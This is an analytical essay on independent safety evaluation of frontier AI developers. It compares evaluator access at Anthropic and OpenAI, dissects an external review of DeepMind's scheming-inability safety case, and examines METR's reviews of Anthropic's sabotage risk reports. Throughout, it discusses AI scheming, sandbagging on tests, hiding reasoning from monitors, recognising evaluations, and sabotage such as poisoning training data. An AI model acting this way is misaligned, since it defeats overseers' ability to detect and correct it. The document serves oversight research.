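| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
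| Internal messaging | Internal tools roughly comparable to those of the risk assessment teams | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx |
| Further information | Exclusions named in advance | OpenAI may withhold it on grounds of security, intellectual property or feasibility | OpenAI decides |

The description of Anthropic's terms comes from the company itself, as relayed by CNA and by UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Neither mentions messaging, though a risk assessment team presumably uses messaging. The terms apply only to METR, the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, has more limited access and is reviewing a single chapter of the August risk report.

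The companies differ mainly in what outside evaluators can see by default. At Anthropic, METR can see roughly what comparable employees see, apart from certain exclusions. At OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce can see what the parties have agreed on, and they need OpenAI's approval to go further. An evaluator on OpenAI's terms may do excellent work on the agreed question but has less freedom to follow an unexpected lead.

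According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will investigate whether training encourages models to try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will be able to query intermediate versions of models and study the results of training runs, including the available reasoning text and the rewards the models received. This is considerably more access than most outside testers get. But if Apollo finds no subversion during internal use, that finding will cover only the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to. It will be strong evidence about other models and periods only if the selection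 was representative.

The restrictions on conversation are tighter than those on data. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo must go through the company to follow up on confidential information. Apollo secured a promise that OpenAI will not withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but it will be difficult to tell whether OpenAI keeps it, since a refusal on security grounds looks the same whether or not the data are unfavourable.

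Transluce has a partial remedy for this, though OpenAI can still refuse its requests. It will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can also raise disputes over access with OpenAI's executives and with the Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

METR's pilot at OpenAI is narrow in a different way. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample versions of the model from that run, read records of its training and tests, and see what OpenAI's monitoring flagged. It sets its own priorities within the run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.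 METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. An assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on agreement about its scope.

Goodfire's terms are the least specific. The company will have "deep access" to internal models and systems, which it will use to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire plans to publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi compares this to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but by itself it gives outsiders little basis for checking claims about them.

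### "Employee-like access"

Critics of the OpenAI pilots mostly welcome the work but object that OpenAI promised more. Von Arx pointed out that the scopes were narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She asked people to imagine being an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Thezvi objected that none of the pilots tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

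OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can request statements from the company about things they have learned informally. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, described the access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

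That description is fair, but "some" access is much less than an employee has. Transluce, which has an incentive to present its own access favourably, wrote that the pilot was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of an industry standard explains why the terms differ between assessors. It does not explain why they fall short of the promise, because Altman himself chose the comparison with employees and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can examine. That argument does not discredit every finding, since METR could still discover serious misbehaviour in the one training run it examines, but it is a much stronger argument against clearing the whole company when assessors find no problems.

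Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to employee-like access, and because it covers the company's risks, incidents and practices, it also comes closer to Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2. Its clearest weakness is capacity. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get teams of them. He offered no evidence specific to Anthropic, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests that he is right about the volume of documents. A continuing presence helps because the six can return to what they missed, although the company will keep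 changing its models and safeguards as they work.

OpenAI's terms may also improve. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results influence release decisions. They have not settled the details. Transluce's account of which requests OpenAI refused during the first six weeks should give an early indication of how much access is likely to widen.

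## How a reviewer tests the argument

A reviewer with good access can still do a poor job by reading a safety case in the order the developer wrote it and agreeing with each step. Safety engineers have a more demanding procedure. The reviewer first establishes what the developer is claiming and what decision the claim is meant to inform, describes the system and its setting, and works out how the system could cause harm. The reviewer then checks the steps of the argument, looks for doubts that would invalidate them, weighs the evidence, writes the strongest case against the conclusion, and states what doubt remains.

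*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports what a team of six found when they tried this on a safety case from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind's researchers had argued in May 2025 that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents and had much less contact with the developer than METR has had with Anthropic. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, without which they could not have done the review.

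### Claims, arguments and evidence

The reviewers used a notation called claims-argument-evidence (CAE), in which a safety case is a tree. The main claim is at the top; *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives the example "The train is safe". Smaller claims support it, and evidence such as test results supports those. At each level, the argument is the reason the lower items justify the higher one. A side claim is a condition that must be true for the argument to hold. For instance, if an engineer argues that a train is safe because its designers have dealt with five hazards, the side claim is that there are no other hazards, which also needs evidence.

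*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way of using this notation, in which engineers make every step deductive if they can. The higher claim must then be true if the lower ones are. Doubts are easier to overlook when the lower claims only make the higher one likely.

A defeater is a specific doubt that would break a step in the argument. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not justify the claim, such as the engineers having tested an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished case is "indefeasibility", which means that the case's authors have searched thoroughly for defeaters and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubt always remains, but the authors must have consciously accepted it.

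Assurance 2.0 is not yet common practice. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), no more than two of 19 practitioners in a survey named it as a way of gaining confidence in a case. Robin Bloomfield, one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, also co-wrote the review of DeepMind's case, so the review partly demonstrates his own method. But readers can judge most of the review's objections without accepting the method.

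### The claim, the decision and the system

The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's text makes a narrower and less certain claim, that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of causing harm through scheming. A reviewer has to know which claim to test, because an example that refutes one may not refute the other.

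DeepMind also did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to set the threshold. The reviewers could not test a claim about an unspecified amount of harm, so they chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This threshold is reasonable and based on a New York AI law and British government guidance, but DeepMind never agreed to it.

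The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. The model card, a summary published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision.

Several of their criticisms depend on this choice. For example, they complained that DeepMind had supplied no hazard log and no numerical target for risk. A company deciding whether to deploy a potentially catastrophic system should have both, although a research paper doesn't need them. DeepMind could reasonably reply that it never meant the paper to justify a deployment, but then the model card's citation of the paper should reassure readers less.

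DeepMind also did not define clearly which system its claim covered. The claim concerned "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included the memory, tools and software that let it carry out long tasks. The reviewers drew their own diagram of the system with 11 components, including the people who assign and approve the model's work. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one of these components, the language model. This is a serious gap because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, such a system's capabilities depend partly on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with.

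Finally, a claim needs to state when it stops applying. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that the argument included no measurable condition for ending this period sooner, even though developers are trying to improve planning and other abilities that would also help a model scheme.

### Routes to harm

A reviewer should list the ways a system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, because people who have just read about three dangers tend to think of variations on them. The reviewers also recommend that team members work individually before comparing notes. They could not fully follow their own advice because they had all read the safety case first.

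DeepMind had considered sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers added routes to harm that involve no scheming. Staff might rely on a model so heavily that they stop understanding its work, or an employee might give it too much access by mistake. Such harm could occur even if all of DeepMind's test results were right, because it doesn't require the model to hide anything. The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is not limited to scheming, though DeepMind could answer that the text of its paper is.

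The list also helps the reviewer decide how strict to be. The reviewers considered how bad the harm could be, how many people and systems were exposed to it, and how easily someone could stop it. They concluded that a deployment decision would need the kind of rigour that aviation engineers apply to their most critical systems.

### The steps of the argument

DeepMind's argument depends on two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. If *H* is severe harm, *S* is stealth and *A* is situational awareness, the argument is

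$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities, the model lacks at least one of them, and so it cannot cause severe harm. The logic is valid, so a critic has to challenge a premise.

The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires both abilities. If either could be enough by itself, the premise weakens to

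$$H \Rightarrow (S \lor A)$$

and DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both. They recommended that it do so.

Two members of the team each checked half of the tree and then criticised the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, but marked ten of them as doubts that DeepMind, to its credit, had already raised, such as the possibility that a model could act too fast for its overseers. DeepMind had not resolved these doubts. It wrote that it expected the safety case to hold in the near future anyway, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

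The most important defeaters concern the premise about oversight. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight should need exceptional stealth to do the same. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. The argument also assumes that companies will oversee AI at least as closely as they oversee people, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind's own list of defeaters casts doubt on both assumptions.

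### Whether two accidents refute the premise

The reviewers looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more, although the headline of the article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn". On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change got past the company's controls without anyone trying to hide it.

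Knight Capital is not a counter-example under the reviewers' own definition, because its losses were less than half the $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike very probably meets the threshold.

Both events were accidents, however, and DeepMind was worried about sabotage. The CrowdStrike outage refutes the literal claim in DeepMind's diagram that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". But the paper's text is about people who intend harm, and an accident cannot directly refute a claim about them.

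The outage is still evidence against the narrower claim. The people and programs that check a change can't see the intention behind it, so if they miss a dangerous change made by mistake, they would probably miss the same change made on purpose. Perhaps employees rarely cause disasters because few want to and those few fear being caught, rather than because the controls would stop them. DeepMind's argument can't rely on good intentions, because it assumes that the model is misaligned. Nobody knows whether anything like the fear of punishment would deter a model either.

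DeepMind could reasonably reply that companies make enormous numbers of changes, and a few of the mistakes turn out to be disastrous by bad luck. A saboteur would need to know in advance which change would do great damage and also pass inspection, which takes skill even if it doesn't take stealth. The accidents therefore refute the claim that a model "could not" cause severe harm without top human-level stealth. But they don't show that a model without that stealth would be likely to succeed, so "almost certainly incapable" could still be right.

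The reviewers' appendix has a more relevant example, the Société Générale case, in which a trader hid unauthorised trades that cost the French bank billions of euros. Because he hid them deliberately, the objection about accidents does not apply. The reviewers mention the case only in passing and assert that it did not involve top human-level covert behaviour. A defender of DeepMind could reply that anyone who deceived a large bank on that scale did have that level of skill. DeepMind did not define "top human-level stealth" precisely enough to settle the disagreement.

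### Weighing the tests

DeepMind's evidence that the model lacked these abilities came from tests that it failed. To weigh a result like this, the reviewer compares its probability if the claim is true, *t*, with its probability if the claim is false, *f*. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the measure

$$\frac{t - f}{t + f}$$

It is near 1 for very strong evidence, 0 for evidence that does not discriminate at all, and negative for evidence against the claim.

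The same test results can support two claims to different degrees, as an example with invented numbers shows. The narrow claim is that a model is bad at tasks like those in the stealth tests. If a model that is bad at those tasks would fail the tests 90% of the time, and a model that is good at them would fail 30% of the time, the measure is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The broader claim is that the model lacks the stealth it would need to cause severe harm in real use. A model that has this ability might still fail the tests 60% of the time, because the tests leave out tools and memory that it would have in deployment, or because it deliberately does badly. With the 90% figure unchanged, the measure falls to 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2.

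The reviewers gave their verdicts in words, and these follow the same pattern. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in deployment, which is the claim DeepMind's safety argument depends on.

The reviewers reached these verdicts by looking at what each test measured. They considered two of the five stealth tests informative. Two others were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, and the last depended as much on planning as on stealth. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were variations on one task, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it gave up too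 soon or used its tools badly, and DeepMind had done nothing to rule out deliberate underperformance.

Two members of the team did the formal weighing. They valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but found that its outputs "were not directly useful". The probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing, which a more precise calculation could not settle. The team left point estimates out of its main findings and recommends the exercise only if there is time.

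Bloomfield and Rushby had themselves advised against numerical scores in most cases. They also cite Graydon and Holloway's study of 12 methods for calculating confidence in such arguments, all of which could produce implausible results.

### The counter-case and the remaining doubt

A developer can answer a list of doubts one at a time without considering them together. A counter-case combines the doubts into one argument. Bloomfield and Rushby define it as a case for the opposite of the main claim, and suggest that a separate team write it. That team has an easier task than the developer because it needs only one strong defeater to undermine the developer's case.

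The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. One concerned DeepMind's use of the tests, and another concerned its reliance on human oversight. In the third, they argued that product tests can never justify deploying a dangerous system without evidence about the organisation behind it. That evidence would cover how the company controls changes to the model, whether anyone could tamper with its tests, who can veto a release, and how competent its safety staff are. In all three, the reviewers argued that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, rather than that it would. This is a weaker conclusion than Bloomfield and Rushby's definition calls for.

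One part of the counter-case about tests proves too much. The reviewers write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below *p*, a tester needs a number of representative trials without a single failure of about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion}$$

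No AI developer could do this, so the objection applies equally to every advanced model. It is a good reason to seek other kinds of evidence, but it doesn't help distinguish a careful safety case from a careless one.

Finally, the reviewer states how much doubt remains. Small doubts can add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims and each is 95% certain, confidence in the conclusion is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The reviewers of DeepMind's case gave no overall figure because they thought it premature to estimate confidence while so many defeaters were unresolved. They found "important gaps and shortcomings" by the standard needed for a deployment decision, but attributed these to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

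Some of the same people later examined whether a customer could reuse DeepMind's safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wanted to write software with a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. They decided that the company could not reuse the case, partly because DeepMind's argument relied on Google's oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. DeepMind had called its argument an inability case, meaning that the model cannot cause the harm. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it was really a control case, meaning that safeguards would prevent the harm.

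They withdrew the premise that oversight works as well on AI as on people, and instead designed specific checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots. Their target was a probability of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months, with a much lower threshold for harm that included any death or a loss of more than $10 million. They did not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything, and 17 of the 18 defeaters in their table are unresolved. They present the draft as a work in progress, and in their scenario it supports a decision to fund further work rather than to deploy the agent.

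### The cost of one round

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on DeepMind's case, roughly four person-months in total. That covered one round of criticism, with no reply from the developer and no second review. Some of the reviewers had never worked on safety cases before.

A faster review seems possible. The team, especially its more experienced members, noticed many of the problems on first reading. The reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing material DeepMind had not published, such as the description of the system and the list of routes to harm. They write that if they had been in closer contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further.

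Language models may also reduce the work of finding defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. People had scored the parts of each defeater as absent, generic or specific, and the study tries to automate this scoring. Until that works reliably, reviewers who generate more defeaters will also have more to sort by hand.

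Speed matters because the models change quickly. Three months is most of the four months for which DeepMind expected its argument to hold. The review appeared almost a year after the safety case, when it was more useful as guidance for future safety cases than as a check on any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers record no response to their criticisms, and DeepMind does not appear to have answered them publicly. So readers can't tell whether the missing hazard analysis and system description exist inside the company, or whether DeepMind has an answer to the counter-examples.

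## What reviews of Anthropic's risk reports found

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published reviews of five Anthropic risk assessments, the longest public series of reviews for any one developer. METR accepted Anthropic's overall judgement of catastrophic risk every time, even when it had serious complaints about how Anthropic supported or presented it. The series is therefore mainly evidence of what a reviewer adds when the developer's conclusion is probably right.

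### Questions before publication

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for obligations that its framework might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using. Sabotage here meant autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine routes to harm, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

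METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for autonomy. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one.

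In one of its answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down, so anyone monitoring its reasoning would see nothing unusual. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the clearest case in the five reviews of an outsider's question leading Anthropic to correct a factual claim about the model.

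METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which is mildly reassuring.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR added some of these 12 after the earlier draft, so it must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. It probably dropped some because Anthropic changed its report and others because Anthropic explained itself better, but METR does not say how many it dropped for each reason. Of the 16 claims it graded, METR agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

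### A doubt that kept coming back

METR mostly agreed with two of the claims, those about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. The model might also have learned to recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing. Anthropic relied heavily on those tests, so METR thought the company had overstated what they could rule out.

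METR still considered the danger unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. The first reason might also apply to the next model, but the second gets weaker as models become more capable.

By the time of the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the same doubt had become METR's primary disagreement with Anthropic. METR again saw an unredacted report and other internal material. According to METR (2026), it also drew on its own measurement of the model's abilities and on preliminary results from tests it had not released. This time METR also had examples of mild misbehaviour that had escaped Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it suspected that there was more. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought that several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

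On 3 March Anthropic gave METR a revised version of the report, and METR reviewed that too. METR still advised readers to use its review of the 11 February version. This is sensible for anyone who wants to judge Anthropic's unaided work, because the revised version already reflects some of the criticism.

In August Anthropic itself acknowledged, in the limitations of its misalignment chapter, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the chapter for METR in October, working only from the internal report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. After Anthropic commented on the review, METR made small improvements to its wording and method but did not change any of the review's conclusions.

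In the chapter, Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that runs through its behaviour and has gone unnoticed. It cites four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, details of the current models' training, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger overall claim is justified only if the four are at least partly independent.

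Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 9 and that each line of evidence divides them by three. Four independent lines divide the odds by 81, which leaves a probability of about 0.14%. But the current assessment and the results from earlier models may not be independent, because a model that recognises tests could pass for the same reason that earlier models did. If those two lines count as one, the odds fall only by a factor of 27, and the probability is about 0.41%, three times as high. Both figures are small, but if a developer reports only words like "unlikely", readers can't tell which it means.

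### The missing survey answer

METR's most critical review, published on 8 May 2026, concerned Anthropic's February claim about automated research. That claim relied heavily on the survey in which none of 16 staff expected the model to replace an entry-level researcher soon.

METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response to a survey question as a negative one. If the employee had skipped the question about replacing a researcher, the true result was none out of 15 rather than none out of 16. Statistically, this hardly matters. If *n* people chosen at random all say no, the largest share of "yes" answers in the wider staff that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

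$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is about 17% for 16 people and 18% for 15. But METR was right to class the miscount as a significant issue, because readers of the report had no way to discover it and it made the evidence look slightly more reassuring than it was.

The same formula illustrates METR's complaint about the sample size, because even if everyone surveyed says "no", one in six employees could still disagree. METR also objected to the survey's framing and coarse questions. If all 16 employees had put the chance of a replacement within three months at 40%, below the survey's 50% cut-off, Anthropic would have reported the same zero, even though a chance that high would alarm many readers. METR added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

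METR's last major objection would have applied even to a perfect survey. METR thought Anthropic had considered only full automation, and so had missed the possibility that a large acceleration short of that could also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

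A defender of Anthropic could plausibly argue that its staff used the model every day and knew it could not do their jobs, and that this knowledge was good evidence even if a small survey conveyed it badly. But outsiders would have to trust the staff's impression, and publishing the evidence was meant to reduce their need to do so.

Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* takes those changes into account and still concludes that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. A miscount is easy to correct, but the larger objections called for new surveys or other kinds of evidence.

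METR had recommended both, and in particular asked for leading indicators of AI progress. Anthropic's August report discussed leading indicators and estimated how much research had sped up. This fits METR's advice, although Anthropic may have been planning it anyway.

### An acceleration of 1.97

The new estimates led to the next dispute. Under Anthropic's framework, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a second way to cross it, which METR calls an early warning threshold, with three conditions that must all be met. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the normal pace of progress in AI capabilities. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Continuing the trend must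 also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of the August report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR had also seen the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the true overall figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

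The public report's wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL, a Utah news outlet.

An estimate this close to the line says very little about which side of it the truth is on. METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled came with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That range concerns a later period, but it gives an idea of how uncertain such estimates are. Suppose it is a 95% interval and that errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, which gives a standard deviation σ of about 0.21. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a factor estimated at 1.97 is really above 2 is

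$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(2/1.97)}{\sigma}\right) \approx 47\%$$

Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which lowers the figure. The conditions about the cause of the acceleration and its likely continuation lower it further. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the acceleration during 2025, though it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

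METR's conclusions, published on 5 November, are consistent with this arithmetic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July, the last date the report covers, was low. It considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read her colleagues' separate assessment and thought the threshold "has already been crossed". She was writing in November, so she may not disagree with them about whether it had been crossed by July.

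The two halves of METR's verdict are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The second half matters because crossing the threshold can make an outside review compulsory. The company also plans stricter internal controls at that point, including a record of all critical AI development activity, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour. A developer that rates the risk correctly but is late to recognise that it has crossed the threshold could therefore take these precautions too late.

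### How Anthropic replied

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied to METR on the day it published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He defended Anthropic's redactions but accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work on acceleration. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its framework.

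Anthropic gave part of the answer sooner, in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, it said it had met the threshold.

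There is only weak evidence that this was a concession to METR. Anthropic issued its warning on 2 November, before the review was public. METR's researchers had been working with the company's data and staff since August, so either side could have influenced the other. Anthropic also gave a different reason for its decision, saying it was based on what the company expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In a system card of 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. This evidence does not establish whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

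Zinner points out that the prospectus does not say which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR could at least compare the claim of "less than two" with the company's data, while readers of the prospectus have much less evidence for checking the new claim. The new claim needs less corroboration, though, because it is the more alarming of the two. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Like McCandlish, Anthropic promised in the Mythos 5.2 system card to say more about acceleration soon.

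### Reviews that come after release

Customers or Anthropic's own staff were already using the models in all five reports when METR published its reviews. Four of the reports had also been public for weeks or months by then.

| Report | Report published | Review published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 0 |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | March 2026 | At least 20 |
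| February report, automated research | 24 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 73 |
| August report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
| August report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

The date of the August report comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The last review appeared 113 days after 15 July, so the models it describes were nearly four months out of date, and METR itself estimated that progress in the field had become unusually fast.

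The pilot review was no faster than the others. METR received the draft on 20 August 2025 and published 69 days later, about the same as the gaps for the three most recent reviews. But in the pilot, Anthropic waited for METR before publishing, which gave METR the chance to get the report corrected before anyone relied on it. The wait also meant that customers used the models for those ten weeks without a report. A developer could avoid much of this delay by bringing in the reviewer while it is still testing the model.

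A late review cannot affect the original decision to use a model, but the developer can still withdraw the model, restrict what it may do, or improve the monitoring around it. Withdrawal would not undo the damage if the model had already hidden a back door in code or tampered with training data, which are two of the routes to harm in the pilot report.

Late reviews probably have more influence on the next model and report. In the pilot review, METR originally proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning during training, and noted that the company had since suggested steps toward this for future models. The May review came out 98 days before the August report, which left time to act on it. The November findings could still affect the next risk report, due by February 2027.

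Reviewers also have more evidence if they wait until after a model's release. METR said that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 in March if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and it relied on similar evidence in May. Such a period is good evidence against dangers that would appear quickly, but much weaker evidence against slow or hidden sabotage, which is the kind that most concerned METR. The evidence also did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it can't show that the decision was well-founded at the time.

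### Three kinds of fault

The faults METR found were errors of presentation, weak inferences or doubtful conclusions. "Presentation" includes leaving out information that Anthropic could easily have given. The table's numbers cover every issue in METR's published list for the pilot but only METR's main objections for the other reviews, so the numbers for those reviews are minimums.

| Review | Presentation | Weak inference | Wrong conclusion |
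|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Some gaps | 1, and several weak supporting claims | 0 |
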